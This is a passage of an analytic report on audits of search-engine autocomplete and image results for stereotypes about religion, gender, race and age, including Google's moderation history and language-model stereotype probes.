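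Baker and Potts also included the word "people" as a control, and it produced the highest proportion of negative questions. Most of these asked why people do hurtful things. Someone who asks why people bully others is complaining about bullies, not about people in general. A high share of negative questions therefore partly reflects what people use "why" questions for. Differences between groups are better evidence of stereotyping, particularly where the questions attribute a fixed trait to a group's members, such as lisping to gay men.

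Sorting by hand requires judgement, too. "Why do gay people exist" may express contempt or a student's curiosity about evolution. A coder sees only the words and has to guess or apply a rule that will sometimes be wrong.

In May 2013 the British press picked up the study. A headline in the Daily Mail's *How Google's autocomplete reveals racist, sexist and homophobic searches* (2013) said researchers claimed the search function "perpetuates prejudices", and the article's web address included the question of whether Google was making us racist. In CASS's *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’* (2013), a post for the pair's research centre at Lancaster, Potts protested that the coverage reversed their argument. They had written that people may have "taught stereotypes to search engines", meaning that users might have made Google racist. They had not studied anyone reading the suggestions, so they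 had not found that suggestions increase prejudice.

Potts was right about the question of making people racist, but the newspaper didn't invent the word "perpetuates". The paper's title refers to "Google and the perpetuation of stereotypes", and the publisher's release said that autocomplete perpetuates them. Baker and Potts also described a loop in which frequent questions become suggestions, people click on them, and the clicks keep them on the list. Both users and Google contribute to that loop. Baker speculated that young or uncritical readers might absorb the stereotypes and that people who already held them might feel vindicated.

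The pair proposed a button for reporting offensive suggestions, so that the users who had supplied the stereotypes could help to remove them. They also wanted somebody to follow the links beneath the questions. Nic Subtirelu, a doctoral student in linguistics, did this for "why do black people have big lips". According to CASS, he found some pseudo-science and white supremacist material, but also pages whose writers tried to answer honestly and pointed out that the question takes European features as the norm. He suggested that critics of racism write pages that would turn up for such questions. An audit of suggestions alone will miss cases where an offensive suggestion leads to a page that disputes it.

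### What the UN Women advertisements could prove

The UN Women campaign, which also used autocomplete suggestions, appeared in October 2013, five months after the headlines about Baker and Potts. Christopher Hunt, the art director, told UN Women that his team at the advertising agency had come across the searches, been shocked, and decided to do something with them. The team thus began with the worst suggestions and built the campaign around them. Baker and Potts, by contrast, kept the dull questions as well as the offensive ones, which allowed them to compare groups.

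The advertisements are good evidence that Google displayed certain words on 9 March 2013. The Next Web's *These UN ads use Google autocomplete to show many people think women* (2013) notes, citing Adweek, that the searches were done in the United States. The advertisements can't show how many partial searches the agency tried, how many harmless suggestions it left out, or what Google would have suggested for "men should". They are also weak evidence of public opinion, because people on either side of a religious dispute might search for "women cannot be bishops".

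In the text accompanying its follow-up video, *The Autocomplete Truth* (2013), UN Women gives the date of the search and urges viewers to try it themselves, which is more open than most advertising. Repeating the search later tests whether the suggestions have lasted, but a different list would not show that the agency had made anything up.

People disagreed about whom the campaign accused. Noble thought it excused Google by blaming users. The German broadcaster DW reported that UN Women considered Google sexist for offering such suggestions. But the remark DW quoted from Nanette Braun of UN Women, that search engines "show us how much prejudice there still is against women", is much closer to Noble's reading.

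The advertisements prompted researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute to map what Google suggested about different countries. Google associated many countries with "hot" or "cold", and only Thailand with both. But "hot" doesn't always refer to the weather, so a map of the word mixes climate with other meanings. Auditors who code suggestions about gender or religion face the same problem with more loaded words.

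In New Zealand, the doctoral student Steven Elers was researching how advertisers portray Maori when he typed "Maori are" into Google and got the suggestions "stupid", "lazy", "scum" and "violent". Google disabled them within days of being contacted by the NZ Herald. Elers's paper, *Maori Are Scum, Stupid, Lazy* (2014), attributes the suggestions to the volume of racist posts online. Baker and Potts had attributed such suggestions to earlier searches. Google uses both, so either explanation could be right for a given suggestion.

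### The template in Arabic

*Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (2024), which studies YouTube, notes that most studies of autocomplete have used general search engines, especially Google. Most have also used English. For *Google Autocomplete Search Algorithms and the Arabs' Perspectives on Gender*, Al-Abbas, Haider and Hussein typed Arabic question words before the words for "men" and "women" on Google's Egyptian site. They obtained 190 questions and, like Baker and Potts, sorted them by the qualities they referred to.

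The questions portrayed men as cheaters and liars, but also as emotionally strong and cleverer than women. Others presupposed that men admire young women, want several wives and prefer sons to daughters. Women were portrayed as scheming, materialistic, emotional and sensitive. Neither list is wholly negative or positive, so a single score for negativity would miss much of their content. The questions about cheating and lying may well come from women asking about their husbands, but the suggestions don't show who typed them.

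The title refers to the views of "the Arabs", but the study covers only 190 questions on Egypt's version of Google. The researchers chose Egypt for its large number of internet users. The results may hold for Morocco or Iraq, but confirming that would require searches there. Al-Abbas and colleagues also warn that the generalisations in the questions may be exaggerated.

### From search boxes to language models

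Researchers also used the template to study which stereotypes language models had picked up. These models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Earlier tests relied on examples that people had written, and people leave out stereotypes they don't know or would rather not mention. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, 2021) collected stereotypes from search engines instead, on the theory that people are franker when they search at home.

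They listed 382 groups, from Buddhists to plumbers, and inserted each into five templates. For groups of people, these were "Why are [group] so", "What makes [group] so", "How come [group] are so", "Why are [group] always so" and "Why are all [group] so". They used short templates because longer phrases had produced few suggestions. Between January and May 2021, they sent the queries to Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. They cleaned the results by hand, removing ungrammatical completions, references to passing trends such as particular video games, and neutral questions such as why a group is "so called". About 2,000 stereotypes remained, covering 274 groups.

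| Category | Stereotypes | Category | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 713 | Age | 171 |
| Race | 412 | Lifestyle | 123 |
| Country | 396 | Political | 50 |
| Gender | 198 | Religion | 36 |

These counts depend heavily on the researchers' choices. They searched for 115 professions but only ten religious groups, and they classed "Jews" under race. Because they removed the neutral completions, the collection can't show what share of suggestions are stereotypes, though a list of stereotypes was enough for testing language models.

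Some entries are doubtful as stereotypes. The examples for black people include "athletic" and "loud", but also "hated", and those for Mormons include "misunderstood". "Hated" fills the same slot in the template as "loud", but it describes what other people do, and someone who asks why black people are so hated may be appalled by the hatred.

The results also differed between search engines. Google had switched off suggestions for some frequently targeted groups, and Yahoo supplied most of the offensive entries. None of the three engines produced any stereotypes about gay, bisexual or transgender people, although Baker and Potts had found gay people among the most negatively stereotyped groups eight years earlier. The stereotypes can hardly have disappeared, so moderation probably explains the difference.

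Choenni and colleagues then gave the templates to language models with the final word blank and checked how many of the collected stereotypes appeared among the top 200 predictions. Words such as "good" are likely after almost any group, so they ranked the predictions by how typical each one was of the group in question:

typicality = log [ P(word | template with the group) ÷ P(word | template with the group left blank) ]

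P is the probability the model assigns to the word. If "strict" is as likely after "Why are parents so" as when no group is named, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. If it is five times as likely, the score is the logarithm of five. The score measures association, whether or not the association is true.

Most of the models reproduced stereotypes about countries best. Further training on news visibly changed their associations after about a thousand articles. One model's words for police officers included "cold" and "deadly" after it trained on *The New Yorker*, while training on Fox News added "polite" and "loyal". The models were early and small by present standards, but the technique doesn't depend on their size. DisinfoLab's *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with Google's search box more directly, on the assumption that search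 engines might one day use such models to write their suggestions.

### How much depends on the wording?

A question that begins "Why are Muslims so" presupposes that Muslims share some trait, so almost any completion will name one. This makes such templates efficient for collecting stereotypes. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to how common stereotypes are among all searches about Muslims, most of which may be about prayer times or holidays.

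In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) measured how much the exact wording of a query matters, which few studies have done. In November 2023 they queried both engines about 146 groups. For Google they used one English template, "Why are [group] so". For Baidu they used two Chinese translations of it with the same meaning, one formal and one conversational. The formal version produced 1,179 suggestions and the conversational one 1,176, but only 579 were the same. An auditor who used only one version would have missed about a third of all the suggestions the two produced. Sending the queries from China, Italy or Singapore made no difference to the results.

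Many suggestions did not fit the query. A query about schoolgirls, for example, might bring up a question about depressed teenagers or the number of female students at American universities. Liu and colleagues classed 53% of Google's suggestions and 41% of Baidu's as inconsistent in this way. They also had to interpret missing suggestions. Google returned none for many groups, probably to avoid stereotypes. Baidu returned none for some groups that few Chinese users are likely to search for, such as "hipsters" and "boomers", which were on the list because it came from research centred on the United States.

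Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to label each full sentence as positive, neutral or negative for the suggestions that kept to the question. More than half were negative in every category they could score, except nationality on Google. They call this a "pervasive and worrisome negative bias". Baker and Potts's results suggest some caution, because their control, "people", had produced the most negative questions of all, and Liu and colleagues report no such control. Some of the suggestions counted as negative, such as "lonely" and "poor" for millennials, could also come from someone who sympathises with the group.

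The comparison between the two engines is more informative but slightly uneven. Baidu was tested with two templates for each group and Google with one, so Baidu's larger number of suggestions partly reflects the extra template. Nobody tried a second English wording on Google, which might have changed its results as much as the second Chinese wording changed Baidu's.

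## What have audits found about religion, and what did blocking suggestions change?

For years Google was reluctant to interfere with what its software produced, but it now offers no suggestions for many groups. Complaints about religion contributed a lot to this change. One of the earliest was about web results rather than suggestions.

### The top result for "Jew"

In March 2004, a Google search for "Jew" found more than 1.72 million pages, and the first was Jew Watch, an antisemitic site. The ranking surprised David Krane, Google's director of corporate communications, but he refused to change it by hand. In Jewish Journal's *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004), he says that "Google merely reflects what is on the Web" and that the company would step in only if a page broke the law. *The Politics of SERPs* (Battelle, 2004) quotes a New York Times report that the site had ranked first for three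 years. Krane told the newspaper that Google found the result offensive, but that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes".

That ranking function relied heavily on links. *The Google Dilemma* (Grimmelmann, 2009) explains that Google counted each link to a page as a vote for it and used the link's words to work out what the page was about. The wording of the query probably mattered too. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020), many people suspected that writers with antisemitic views used the singular noun "jew" more than others did, so the query favoured their pages.

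Google now explains offensive results in a similar way. Google's *Maximise access to information* says they are likely when the query uses the same language as the offensive pages. An auditor's choice between "Jew", "Jews" and "Jewish people" therefore also affects whose pages the search engine is likely to favour. Google says offensive results are also likely when few reliable pages exist on the topic, which is known as a data void. Search Engine Land's *Antisemitic memes in image results highlight vulnerabilities in search* blames data voids for memes that appeared on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

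In 2004 a Jewish activist asked people with websites to link the word "jew" to Wikipedia's article. Some neo-Nazi sites responded by linking the word to Jew Watch, but Wikipedia eventually ranked above it. Bar‐Ilan (2006) notes in *Web links and search engine ranking* that ranking by links assumes a link conveys appreciation for a page. Here people linked to one page to push another down, so the order of the results partly depended on which side had recruited more helpers.

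The campaign also petitioned Google to remove Jew Watch from its results. Google did not change the ranking but put a notice above the results that read, "Offensive Search Results. We're disturbed about these results as well." The Independent quotes a later statement from Google that it did not remove pages simply because they were unpopular or drew complaints.

Grimmelmann, a law professor, argues that people's opinions did affect the ranking. Google's programmers chose the criteria, and different criteria would have put different pages first. Google also intervened when it saw a reason to. In 2002 it demoted Search King, an Oklahoma company whose clients linked to one another to raise their rankings. Search King sued and lost, because a federal court held in 2003 that Google's rankings were speech protected by the First Amendment. That reasoning would presumably have allowed Google to demote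 Jew Watch too, so Google chose to leave it in first place.

### "Are Jews evil"

Google acted much faster over autocomplete. On 4 December 2016, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr described in the Guardian what Google suggested when she began typing questions about groups. Media Diversity Institute's *Google in Russian* recounts that the first suggestion for "are women" was "are women evil" and the fourth for "are Jews" was "are Jews evil". CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016) reported that Google had removed both. But "are Muslims" still brought up "bad", which Cadwalladr's article had also mentioned. Google said it had acted within hours of hearing about the problem on the Friday, but did not explain why it had changed only some suggestions.

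The suggestion about Muslims is odd because Google had blocked a very similar query years before. Search Engine Land's *Google Disables Some Nationality-Based Search Suggestions* reports that "muslims are" stopped producing suggestions, and that Google said it had done this deliberately under its policy on violence and hate speech. If that block was still in force in 2016, reversing the two words was enough to get around it.

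Google defended itself in two ways. Jewish Ledger's *Google removes ‘are Jews evil’ search suggestion* quotes the company as saying that 15% of the searches it sees every day are new, so unpleasant terms may appear unexpectedly. This explains why no filter can list every offensive phrase in advance, but it is a weak excuse for this one, since Google mostly suggests common or fast-rising searches and "are Jews evil" was unlikely to be new. The company also said that its search results reflect content across the web, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. Krane had said much the same in 2004, but this time Google removed the suggestion anyway.

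The web results took longer to fix. On 12 December, Fortune (2016) reported that a search for "did the holocaust happen" led to a page on the white supremacist site Stormfront. A search for "holocaust" alone led to Wikipedia and academic sites. However, the search engine suggested the longer question to anyone who typed "did the hol", which brought them closer to the Stormfront page.

Later that month, Google said that when "non-authoritative information ranks too high", it would rather improve its ranking software than remove pages one by one. Calling information non-authoritative is a judgement about the quality of pages, which is hard to reconcile with Krane's claim that objectivity ruled out any changes. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, praised Google's approach in *Google Addresses Questions Regarding a Holocaust-Related Search Result* (2016). The ADL had been more lenient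 in 2004, when one of its regional directors said that people couldn't really ask Google not to list Jew Watch.

Almost a year after Google removed a few suggestions, Wired still found offensive ones about religion, race and gender, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Autocomplete Still Makes Vile Suggestions*. The Eticas Foundation cites a 2017 report that the first suggestion for "does Islam" was "does Islam permit terrorism".

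Suggestions for "are jews" also returned. A writer at Santa Clara University typed the phrase while preparing to teach Cadwalladr's article, expecting no suggestions, but got four: "a race", "white", "christians" and "circumcised". "Are zoroastrians" produced similar questions, such as whether they are vegetarian. On that occasion, at least, Google could suggest questions about Jews without the hostile ones.

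### What the rules cover

By 2018 Google's rules barred hateful suggestions about people's religion, race, ethnic origin, nationality, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, age, disability or veteran status. In a post that year, Google announced that it would soon remove any suggestion that people could reasonably see as hateful or prejudiced towards a person or group, whatever the trait. It also extended its ban on violent suggestions to those that glorify or trivialise atrocities, or disparage their victims. Google allowed some exceptions, such as a sensitive song lyric or book title if the suggestion included a word like "lyrics" or "book".

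In the same post, Google insisted that these are "predictions" and not "suggestions", because the feature is meant to complete a search the user already intended. That is a fair description of how the software works, but a person who types "are jews" could be about to ask many things, and if "evil" is on the list, they will see it even if they didn't have it in mind.

Google's current policy on hateful content, last updated in March 2023, includes all the traits in the earlier list. It adds any other characteristic associated with systemic discrimination or marginalisation, such as caste, refugee status, immigration status, poverty or homelessness. Google's harassment policy also forbids denying an atrocity, which would cover a suggestion that the Holocaust never happened, though perhaps not the question "did the holocaust happen".

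One of Autocomplete's additional rules forbids suggestions that accuse a person or group of "serious malevolent acts" without well-established evidence, which might apply to claims that a religious group supports terrorism. Google may still allow a suggestion that would otherwise break the rules if it has an educational, historical or artistic context, or helps people understand current events. Google could plausibly allow or block a question about religious violence under these rules.

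Web results remain under much looser rules. Google says this is because people may take its search features to be more credible than ordinary results, and because it doesn't want suggestions to shock anyone. It still removes some web results, for instance to comply with national law. It removes content that illegally glorifies the Nazi party from its German service, and content that unlawfully insults religion from its Indian one. An auditor who compares results about Hindus in India and Britain may therefore be measuring a difference between the two countries' laws.

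### Religion compared with age and gender

Google's policy protects people equally against hateful suggestions about their religion, age and gender, but Leidinger and Rogers (2023) found large differences in practice. In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, they compared the content and negativity of suggestions from Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo.

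Alina Leidinger and Richard Rogers, both of the University of Amsterdam, drew their groups partly from the list by Choenni and colleagues. They removed slang terms and rearranged the categories to match the traits in Google's policy, according to their later paper, *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024). That later paper's version of the list has 171 groups, 11 of them religious: atheists, Buddhists, Catholics, Christians, Hindus, Jews, Mormons, Muslims, Protestants, Sikhs and "religious people". Leidinger dates the searches to 2022 in *How safe are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*.

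The table summarises the results, with examples from their slides for *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* (2023).

| Search engine | Moderation | Treatment of religion | Example of a stereotype that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Heaviest | Heavy moderation | "Why are women so": "sensitive", "controlling" |
| DuckDuckGo | Strong, with gaps | Often no suggestions | "Why are men so": "shallow", "self-absorbed" |
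| Yahoo | Lightest | Mostly permissive | "Why are Jews so": "cheap", "rich" |

Across the three search engines, moderation was heavy for religion, sexual orientation, political groups, and peoples or ethnic communities. It was lighter for age and gender, where suggestions included derogatory stereotypes.

Google's published rules don't explain this, since they name all three traits. One possible reason is that the rules forbid hatred and disparagement, but not stereotypes as such. A moderator might remove a suggestion that Jews are cheap but allow one that women are sensitive. Another possible reason is that many everyday searches mention women, men or children, so switching off those suggestions would inconvenience far more users than switching off suggestions about Sikhs. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers could see only what the search engines displayed.

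The 2021 collection by Choenni and colleagues shows a similar pattern after adjusting for the number of groups searched. They found about 16 stereotypes per age group and eight per gender group, but fewer than four per religious group. But these figures combine three search engines and count Jews under race. The religious counts may also be lower simply because people search for fewer stereotypes about Buddhists, for example, than about teenagers.

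For a 2022 report, DisinfoLab, a research group at the American university William & Mary, entered openings such as "how do Christians" and "do atheists" into Google and collected 560 suggestions about religion. The researchers coded 16% as negative, compared with about 42% of Google's suggestions about gender, and 77% as neutral or mixed. By their strict criteria, a suggestion was negative if it linked a religion to a topic not intrinsically tied to it, and flattering stereotypes usually counted as negative too.

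The differences between religions are harder to interpret. Atheists and agnostics had the highest share of negative suggestions on Google, at 31%, compared with 10% for Judaism. Google's shares for Islam and Hinduism were at most 21% and 31%, judging by DisinfoLab's combined averages for Google and a language model. People may ask more hostile questions about atheists than about Jews, or Google may have filtered suggestions about Jews more strictly after its embarrassment in 2016. The language model had no such filter and produced negative text about Judaism 47% of the time, which makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

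### A small body of evidence

Only three of the 176 audits that Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak reviewed considered religion. DisinfoLab also remarked that few figures existed. It cited an informal 2014 study that found suggestions such as "why are atheists so angry" and "why are Sunnis so violent", but said that nobody had yet carried out a formal experiment. DisinfoLab overlooked Baker and Potts, who had counted questions about Muslims and Jewish people in 2013.

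Most of the remaining evidence comes from news reports about a few queries, chosen because the results were shocking, and from studies of many groups, about ten of them religious. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that Google has moderated suggestions about religion more heavily than those about gender, but it is too weak to rank religions by how badly search engines treat them. It also mainly covers suggestions, with little on how web pages and pictures in search results portray Muslims, Hindus or Sikhs.

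In a large audit, *Invisible in Search?*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) searched Google Images for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" in the languages of 35 locations. They used a virtual private network to make their computer appear to be in each place, and cleared the browser after every search. They collected 4,381 images from the top 50 results of each search. Amazon's image-recognition software estimated the gender, age and facial expression of the people in them, and another model classified whether each image showed an atrocity, such as people in a camp, under arrest or dead.

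The images showed men more often than women or children. The researchers had expected the reverse, because memorials and press photographs have often focused on women and children. Women made up about 40% of the people shown and less than half in every country, and about 14% of the people were children. About three quarters of the results showed an atrocity. Nearly all the images for the Italian search from Italy showed one, but fewer than half did for the searches in Hebrew and Serbian. The number of Holocaust memorials in a country did not predict the share of images showing an atrocity.

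Makhortykh and colleagues conclude that Google shows the victims mainly as older men, but the average estimated age was 28. They also didn't check who was in the pictures, so the figures may include camp guards or politicians at memorial ceremonies.

The audit has little to do with religious stereotypes. Neither query mentions Jews or Judaism, and the software did not check for religious dress, symbols or antisemitic caricatures. The finding about atrocities is the most relevant, since it would matter if people saw Jews in search results only as prisoners and corpses. But someone who searches for Holocaust victims is asking for pictures of people who suffered an atrocity. Searches for "Jewish people", "Muslim people" and "Hindu people" would test more directly how Google portrays each group.

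### What an empty suggestion box can tell an auditor

If an auditor types "why are Muslims so" and no suggestions appear, a filter has most likely blocked them. The auditor can't tell from this which suggestions it blocked, how many people search for them, or whether the pages they would find are hostile, scholarly or a mixture.

Liu and colleagues followed Leidinger and Rogers in treating missing suggestions, and suggestions that don't fit the query, as only "potential" moderation. That caution is justified, because suggestions can be missing for other reasons. When "islam is" stopped producing suggestions, some time before the deliberate block on "muslims are", Google blamed a bug. In AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, Bing returned few slanderous suggestions, but the researchers thought Bing might have been too slow for some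 suggestions to appear in the browser. Among queries that did return a suggestion, Bing did worse than Google.

A full list of suggestions may also have been filtered. The four harmless suggestions for "are jews" looked ordinary, and a reader unaware of the 2016 article would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Blocked suggestions also distort averages. DisinfoLab left out most queries that named two traits at once, such as religion and gender, because Google blocked too many of them to compare. Its figures therefore describe only the queries that Google completed. The effect is clearest for sexual orientation, which Leidinger and Rogers found to be heavily moderated, but which had the highest share of negative suggestions of any category on Google in DisinfoLab's data, about 45%. Both findings can be true because a search engine can block suggestions for most queries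 about a category and still show negative ones for the few that remain. A percentage based on those few does not account for the blocked queries.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. If an auditor repeated Baker and Potts's searches about Muslims and Jews today and found far fewer stereotypes, the drop might be due to better filters, fewer people searching for stereotypes, or both.

Auditors can partly get round the filter. Google Trends, which shows how popular searches are, is not subject to the autocomplete removal rules, so a researcher can look up a phrase that Google would never suggest. This sort of data can be informative. The Eticas Foundation cites a 2015 study by Evan Soltas and Seth Stephens-Davidowitz that found a correlation between anti-Muslim searches and hate crimes against Muslims, though this does not show that the searches led to the crimes. However, researchers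 must choose which terms to look up in Google Trends, so they may miss stereotypes that unfiltered suggestions could reveal. They can also use a less strictly moderated search engine such as Yahoo, but its users may search for different things from Google's. When a suggestion is blocked, an auditor can still type the whole question and examine the results.

### Should search engines block suggestions?

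The best argument for blocking suggestions is that users didn't ask for them. A student who types "did the hol" may want to know when the Holocaust happened, and a search engine that suggests a question popular with deniers has introduced the idea. Removing the suggestion leaves web pages in place, and users can still type the full search. It may also interrupt the loop of suggestions and clicks that Baker and Potts described. Users lose so little when "are Jews evil" is removed that the case for removing it holds even if suggestions have little influence on beliefs.

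Switching off every suggestion about a group is harder to justify. A blank for "why do Muslims" hides "why do Muslims fast" along with the insults, and makes a religion seem too dangerous to mention. DisinfoLab reports that bisexual campaigners made a similar complaint in 2014, when Google would not complete the word "bisexual" at all, which made it harder for people to find information. The total blanks that Leidinger and Rogers found on some search engines also go well beyond Google's stated practice of removing an offensive suggestion and its close variants. The harmless suggestions for "are jews" show that a total blank isn't always necessary.

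Blocking has also been uneven. In 2016 Google removed the suggestions about Jews and women but left the one about Muslims, although all three had appeared in the same article. Leidinger and Rogers mention a history of companies patching shocking suggestions after people exposed them, citing Baker and Potts and a separate 2023 study by Rogers. When fixes follow exposure, groups with vocal advocates or sympathetic journalists may do better than small religions, such as Zoroastrianism, that few reporters think to test.

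A third objection is that blocking can make a search engine look less prejudiced without improving its results. In 2004 the problem was a website at the top of the results, which an autocomplete filter would not have moved. A company criticized mainly for its suggestions can easily address the criticism by blocking them and leave its search results unchanged. Relying on blocking carries this risk, although Google also worked on its ranking after the Stormfront case.

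Some users would prefer to decide for themselves which suggestions to hide. In interviews for Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026), people often asked for tools they knew from social media, such as muting and word filters, and for more openness about how moderation works. Personal filters would suit a Muslim user who is tired of seeing insults about Islam, but they wouldn't change what everyone else sees. They could therefore supplement shared rules but not replace them.

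Google already reports certain details of the web results it removes for legal reasons. If it published similar figures for autocomplete, including the number of suggestions it blocks for each religion, researchers could check whether Muslims, Jews and Hindus receive the same protection.

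## What have audits found about age?

Search engines moderate suggestions about age only lightly, so auditors can see more suggestions about age than about religion. But few auditors have studied age, and the audits of age that Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak reviewed all covered gender too. Most of the evidence is therefore about older women, compared either with younger women or with older men.

A theoretical reason to study age and gender together is that discrimination can combine them. Researchers call this "gendered ageism", and they usually mean that ageing counts against women more than against men. *The Sexageism Project Summary Report 2022* (2022) quotes Arber and Ginn's 1991 explanation. In their view, society judges women by their sexual attractiveness, so a woman's standing depends on looking young, whereas a man may become more attractive as he gains money, power and experience.

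Researchers disagree about how generally older women are stereotyped more negatively than older men. A meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) by Angela Shakeri and Michael North, described in PsyPost's *New research reveals aging shifts gender stereotypes in unexpected ways*, found that attitudes towards women and men converge in older age, though it had little data from outside the West. An auditor therefore can't assume that older women will fare worse than older men in search results.

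### Beautiful women and ugly women

For *Identifying Stereotypes in the Online Perception of Physical Attractiveness*, Araújo, Meira and Almeida (2016) searched Google in 42 countries and Bing in 22 for pictures of a "beautiful woman" and an "ugly woman", using each country's official language. They ran the top 50 images from each search through Face++, a service that estimates the age and race of faces, and kept only images with exactly one detectable face. They then dropped countries where either search had fewer than 20 images left, which left all 42 countries for Google but only 17 for Bing.

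For each country, Araújo and colleagues tested whether the "beautiful" women were younger than the "ugly" ones. The "beautiful" women were younger in 29 of the 42 countries on Google (69%) and 14 of the 17 on Bing (82%). These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on a cut-off for statistical significance. Peru was counted with a p-value of 0.0499, while Guatemala was not, with 0.0512. Italy and Denmark showed the pattern on Bing but not on Google. The researchers do not report an overall age gap in years.

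Comparing two searches has the advantage that the researchers didn't need to know how old beautiful women really are. But they didn't search for handsome and ugly men, so their results can't establish gendered ageism, the idea that age counts against women more than men. The Face++ software may also have contributed to the gap by underestimating women's ages in the "beautiful" pictures, if those had more make-up and more flattering lighting.

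The results for race were starker. On Google, black women made up an average of 2% of the "beautiful" pictures and 19% of the "ugly" ones, while white women made up 84% and 65%. Araújo and colleagues report that black women were significantly more common among the "ugly" pictures in 86% of countries on Google and 76% on Bing. But their test was too lenient, because they counted a difference as significant if its z-score, which compares it with the variation expected by chance, was above 0.83. The usual cut-off for a one-sided test at 95% confidence is 1.645. With that cut-off, the difference is still significant in 29 of the 42 countries on Google and nine of the 17 on Bing. This problem doesn't affect the age results, which came from a different test with the standard cut-off.

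A more serious problem with both sets of results is that searches in many of the countries returned the same pictures. A follow-up study, *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (Magno, Araújo and colleagues, 2016), collected up to 100 images per search and gave each one a digital fingerprint that survives resizing. It measured the overlap between two countries by dividing the number of images in both countries' results by the number in either. Countries that shared a language had many images in common, and countries that didn't had almost none. Fifteen of the 42 countries on Google belonged to two clusters, English and Spanish. In the earlier study, Iraq and Saudi Arabia have identical scores for all three racial groups. The 29 countries where "beautiful" women were younger therefore count as far fewer than 29 separate confirmations.

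When Magno and colleagues limited each country's results to local websites, the overlap nearly vanished. The share of black women also rose in almost all the searches for Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia. A woman in Lagos who searches in English may be seeing a standard of beauty from American and British websites.

The follow-up also included the plain search "woman". Its results overlapped slightly more with those for "beautiful woman" (3%) than "ugly woman" (1%), but the figures varied too much between countries for a firm conclusion. It would have been useful to know how old the women in the plain search were, since most people looking for pictures of women don't include "ugly" in their search, but Magno and colleagues analysed only race.

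### What Google suggested about older men and women

Roy and Ayalon (2020), in *Age and gender stereotypes reflected in google's "autocomplete" Function*, recorded what the US version of Google suggested for 720 search terms about older men and women. They coded the suggestions inductively, building their categories from what they read instead of starting with a fixed list. Suggestions about older men were mainly about romance and sexuality, while those about older women centred on changes in the body and on sexual and reproductive health.

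This partly fits Arber and Ginn's account, since older men appear as romantic partners and older women as changing bodies. But sex comes up for both, as romance for men and as a health matter for women, so the contrast depends on where the coders drew the line between romance and health. Another pair of coders might have put a question about older women's sex lives under romance. Inductive coding is good at finding unexpected themes, but its category boundaries are harder to check than those of a list published in advance.

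The suggestions may also reflect who was searching. Many questions about older women's health presumably come from older women, and a suggestion about the menopause may help others with the same worry. Questions about older men may come more often from younger people considering dating one. In English, "older men" often means men older than the speaker, while "elderly men" does not, so the choice of adjective alone could lead to suggestions about romance.

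Roy and Ayalon warn that such search suggestions may spread harmful stereotypes about older adults. This concern is stronger for the suggestions about men than for the medical ones about women, because someone who sees only questions about older men's love lives learns little else about them, while a question about an older woman's symptom isn't necessarily a stereotype.

### Are women younger in Google Images?

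*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) is the largest audit of age so far. The researchers took their search terms from WordNet, a database of English words that lists 3,495 social categories, including jobs such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". They ran the searches in August 2020 from servers in New York, using new Google accounts with no search history, and kept the top 100 images for each. For terms that don't already imply a gender, they added searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor". This gave them 657,035 images with faces.

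Software cropped the faces, and three paid coders judged the gender and age of each one. The coders chose from seven age bands: 0–11, 12–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–54, 55–74 and 75 or over. The researchers numbered the bands from one to seven and averaged the three answers. If two coders chose 25–34 (band four) and one chose 35–54 (band five), the face scored 4.33.

Women scored on average 0.37 of an age band lower than men in the searches that didn't mention gender, and 0.29 lower in those that did. These figures don't convert neatly into years, because one band covers seven years and another covers 20. A gap of 0.37 would result if women and men started with the same ages and 37 of every 100 men then moved up one band. The difference is moderate, and too small to notice in a handful of pictures.

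Most of the age gap remained when the searches covered the female and male versions of every role. Searching this way largely removes differences in how often women and men appear in each role, so it helps to rule out the possibility that women look younger on average only because they appear more often in roles that young people fill.

### Could the coders have been wrong?

Another possible explanation is that the coders misjudged the faces. Women may look younger than they are because of make-up, hair dye or photo filters, and coders who expect women to be young may underestimate their ages. The coders were also young, with about 43% aged 18 to 24 and fewer than 3% aged 55 or over.

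Guilbeault and colleagues tested this by giving coders faces whose real ages they knew, and found that the judgements were accurate and no more biased for one gender than for the other. They also analysed photographs of celebrities, calculating ages from public dates of birth and photograph dates so that coders' prejudice could not affect the results. Across 149,889 celebrity photographs from Google Images, women were on average 5.35 years younger than men. The gap was 6.5 years on the film and television site IMDb and 3.27 years on Wikipedia. On Google, the most common age was in the 20s for women and 50 for men.

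The celebrity figures are weaker evidence about Google's ranking than they seem. Another research team built that collection in 2014 from a list of 2,000 celebrities, the 50 most popular for each year from 1951 to 1990. They searched for each name with each year from 2004 to 2013, for example "Emma Watson 2004". A correct result for that search shows a teenager, regardless of how Google orders its images. The 5.35-year gap therefore mostly reflects the list, on which the women were younger than the men. Guilbeault and colleagues likewise think the celebrity gaps probably come from the entertainment industry. For searches such as "doctor" and "banker", the test of the coders is a more direct answer to the objection.

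### Comparing the pictures with the census

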